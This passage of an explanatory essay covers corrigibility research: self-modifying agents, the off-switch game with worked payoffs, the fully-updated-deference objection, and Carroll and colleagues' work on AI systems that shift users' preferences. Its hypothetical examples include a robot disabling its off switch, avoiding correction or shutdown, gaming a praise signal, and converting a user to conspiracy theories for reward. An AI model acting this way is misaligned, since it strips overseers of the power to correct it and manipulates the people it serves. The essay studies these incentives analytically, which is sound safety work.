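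A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have at the time, so it will install one that gives 1 for everything. A realistic agent will not, because it judges the future by its present function and allows for how the change would affect its actions. An ignorant agent also uses its present function but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now. It is therefore indifferent to the change and might modify itself by accident, like the Mars rover in Everitt and colleagues' example, which drives into a rock and damages its own computer. LeCun's planner would be ignorant in this way if its world model predicted rooms and people but not how the robot's actions affect its own modules.

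The paper proves that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy by its own utility function, any later policy it adopts will also be optimal by that function in the situations the agent actually reaches. This requires the agent to foresee what each modification would do and to judge the outcome by its current utility function. The proof also assumes the agent already knows which actions modify it, which a real robot would have to learn.

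Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this model. An agent that updates its value estimates still follows a single rule that maps its whole history to actions, even if it now acts differently in the same room. The theorem therefore does not rule out the household robot coming to prefer biscuits to tables.

Goal preservation can interfere with learning that the designer wants. Everitt and colleagues point out that if an agent is meant to refine its initial utility function through learning, a realistic agent will have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. It might also stop exploring, because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

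### Correcting a mistaken signal

A realistic agent resists having a mistaken function corrected, like the gridworld agent that avoided its user and kept collecting rocks. Storing the function in read-only memory would not solve this problem, because then neither the agent nor the designers could change it.

Suppose the robot's praise classifier cannot recognise sarcasm. The robot drops a plate, an owner says "Oh, thanks a lot", and the robot receives +1. After this happens a few times, the robot learns to drop plates on purpose. If the owners cannot change the classifier, they can only switch the robot off. But the robot receives no praise while it is off, so if it plans to maximise its signal, it has a reason to disable the switch.

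*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot with a different objective. The robot tries to maximise what a person values, but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

For example, suppose the household robot finds a pile of old papers on the table. Throwing them away is worth 10 to the owner if they are rubbish and −20 if they are important. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot thinks the papers are 70 per cent likely to be rubbish, acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it waits, an owner who knows what the papers are will switch it off only when they are important, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The last column shows what happens if the owner makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time.

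| Robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish | Act at once | Wait, owner never errs | Wait, owner errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 5.7 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

Waiting for a reliable owner gains the robot 6 at 70 per cent confidence, 1 at 95 per cent and nothing at 100 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either well or badly. The benefit comes from what the person's decision reveals, so if the switch went off at random, waiting would never beat the better of acting and switching off.

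The last column shows the effect of human error. A robot that is 95 per cent confident does slightly better by acting without permission, and a completely certain robot does worse if it waits for permission from anyone who might be wrong. Acting without permission is sometimes appropriate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off switch.

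The original analysis of human error in the off-switch game assumes that people are more likely to err when less is at stake and that the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice then depends on only five statistics.

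A designer should not make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what its owners value would not know which plan to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that unnecessary uncertainty made the robot less useful, and that the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Can the uncertainty run out?

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* objects that the robot could reduce its uncertainty without letting anyone switch it off. Suppose the owners walk towards the switch while the robot is tidying. The robot concludes that they do not want tidying and are equally likely to want quiet or company. A compromise would be worth 4 in either case. Switching off is the better of these two options, worth 6, because the owners can then arrange what they want for themselves.

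But the robot could also avoid the switch, observe the owners until it knows which they want, and then provide it so well that the result is worth 10. Letting the owners decide is attractive because the robot expects them to know what they want, but for the same reason the robot can learn by watching them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged that in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective, and that with other sources a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide.

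Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve does not keep an agent open to correction either. According to Arbital, once an agent has learned all it can, it will average over the remaining possibilities and behave as if it had a single fixed utility function. If that function is wrong, the agent has the usual reasons to resist correction. An agent that foresees this outcome may start resisting before it has finished learning.

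*Updated deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment* argues that the objection should not count heavily against the approach, but allows that the approach may have other problems that nobody can solve. A commenter on *Updated deference* points out that designers would still need a learning procedure that reaches the right answer given unlimited data. Many researchers think such a procedure is very hard to write, and they wanted correctable agents so that they would not need one.

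Uncertainty could still be useful for a limited time. A household robot has good reason to wait for its owners' decision when it knows little about them and has few other ways to learn. That reason weakens as the robot learns more, so its designer would need to find errors in the learning procedure early.

### Changing what people praise

The off-switch game assumes that the robot's actions do not change what the owner values. Outside the game, a robot that is rewarded by praise could benefit from changing what its owner praises.

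Suppose the owners thank the household robot once a day for working. If it neglected the work for ten days to entertain them, it would get no thanks at first, but afterwards they would enjoy its company and thank it three times a day. Over H days, working earns H thanks and entertaining earns 3(H − 10), so entertaining is better for any plan longer than 15 days. The robot does not touch its microphone or its reward function, and the owners' thanks are sincere.

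*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem mathematically. In its model, a person has a cognitive state, θ (theta), which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, so a person may rate the same event differently at different times. The AI system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

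In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob dislikes the theories, and the system's reward for showing them is −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which each further step of such content is worth +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, showing them for T steps earns

−100 + 100 × (T − 1)

Converting Bob breaks even over two steps and yields 100 over three. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. The original Bob would never want this, even for a future self who had become a believer. Once converted, he would always want it, even for a future self who had stopped believing, so no policy is best by both his original and his converted standards.

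Carroll and colleagues show that a different story with exactly the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable, even though the original Bob may seem obviously right in this one. The mathematics alone therefore cannot determine which preferences should count. The researchers compared eight possible objectives and found a drawback in each.

| Objective | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Real-time: rate each moment by the person's preferences at that moment | Often rewards the system for changing those preferences |
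| Final: rate everything by the person's last preferences | Ignores any earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial: rate everything by the person's first preferences | Can lock those preferences in |
| Natural shifts: use the preferences the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the person improve on them, and may still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time: as real-time, but preferences must develop as they would have without the system | May leave the system little it can do |
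| Myopic: consider only the next step | Makes the system less capable and still permits some manipulation |
| Privileged: use one set of preferences chosen as correct | Requires someone to choose it, and may still cause influence away from it |
| Unambiguously desirable: act only in ways that every reachable version of the person prefers to inaction | Sometimes only inaction qualifies |

Even the initial objective can give a system a reason to change someone. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it and rates each step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still follows his original preference.

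Changing how far ahead the system plans does not reliably solve the problem either. A short horizon removes the reason to convert Bob, but it can favour clickbait, which pleases users now and loses their trust later. A longer horizon accounts for that loss but gives other kinds of influence more time to increase reward. Carroll and colleagues analyse a simple class of cases in which the system can change a person's preferences once and permanently. They prove that if the average reward after the change is higher than any the system could get without it, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile.

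They remain cautiously optimistic, because people can usually help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences count when a person changes. But people who help a friend are not usually rewarded for every change in the friend's tastes.

The paper is theoretical and does not measure how much any real system changes its users. Developers commonly train language models on the judgements of people who have already read the answers, which resembles the final objective. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this training may help explain why models flatter people or hide information from them. The evidence is indirect, because flattery might earn a good rating without changing what the rater values in the long run.

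Recommender systems are a closer match to Bob's case. Those trained by reinforcement typically add up clicks or other engagement over time, and the system has helped to produce the state of mind in which users engage. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. By their analysis, longer horizons could remove one harmful incentive while strengthening others.
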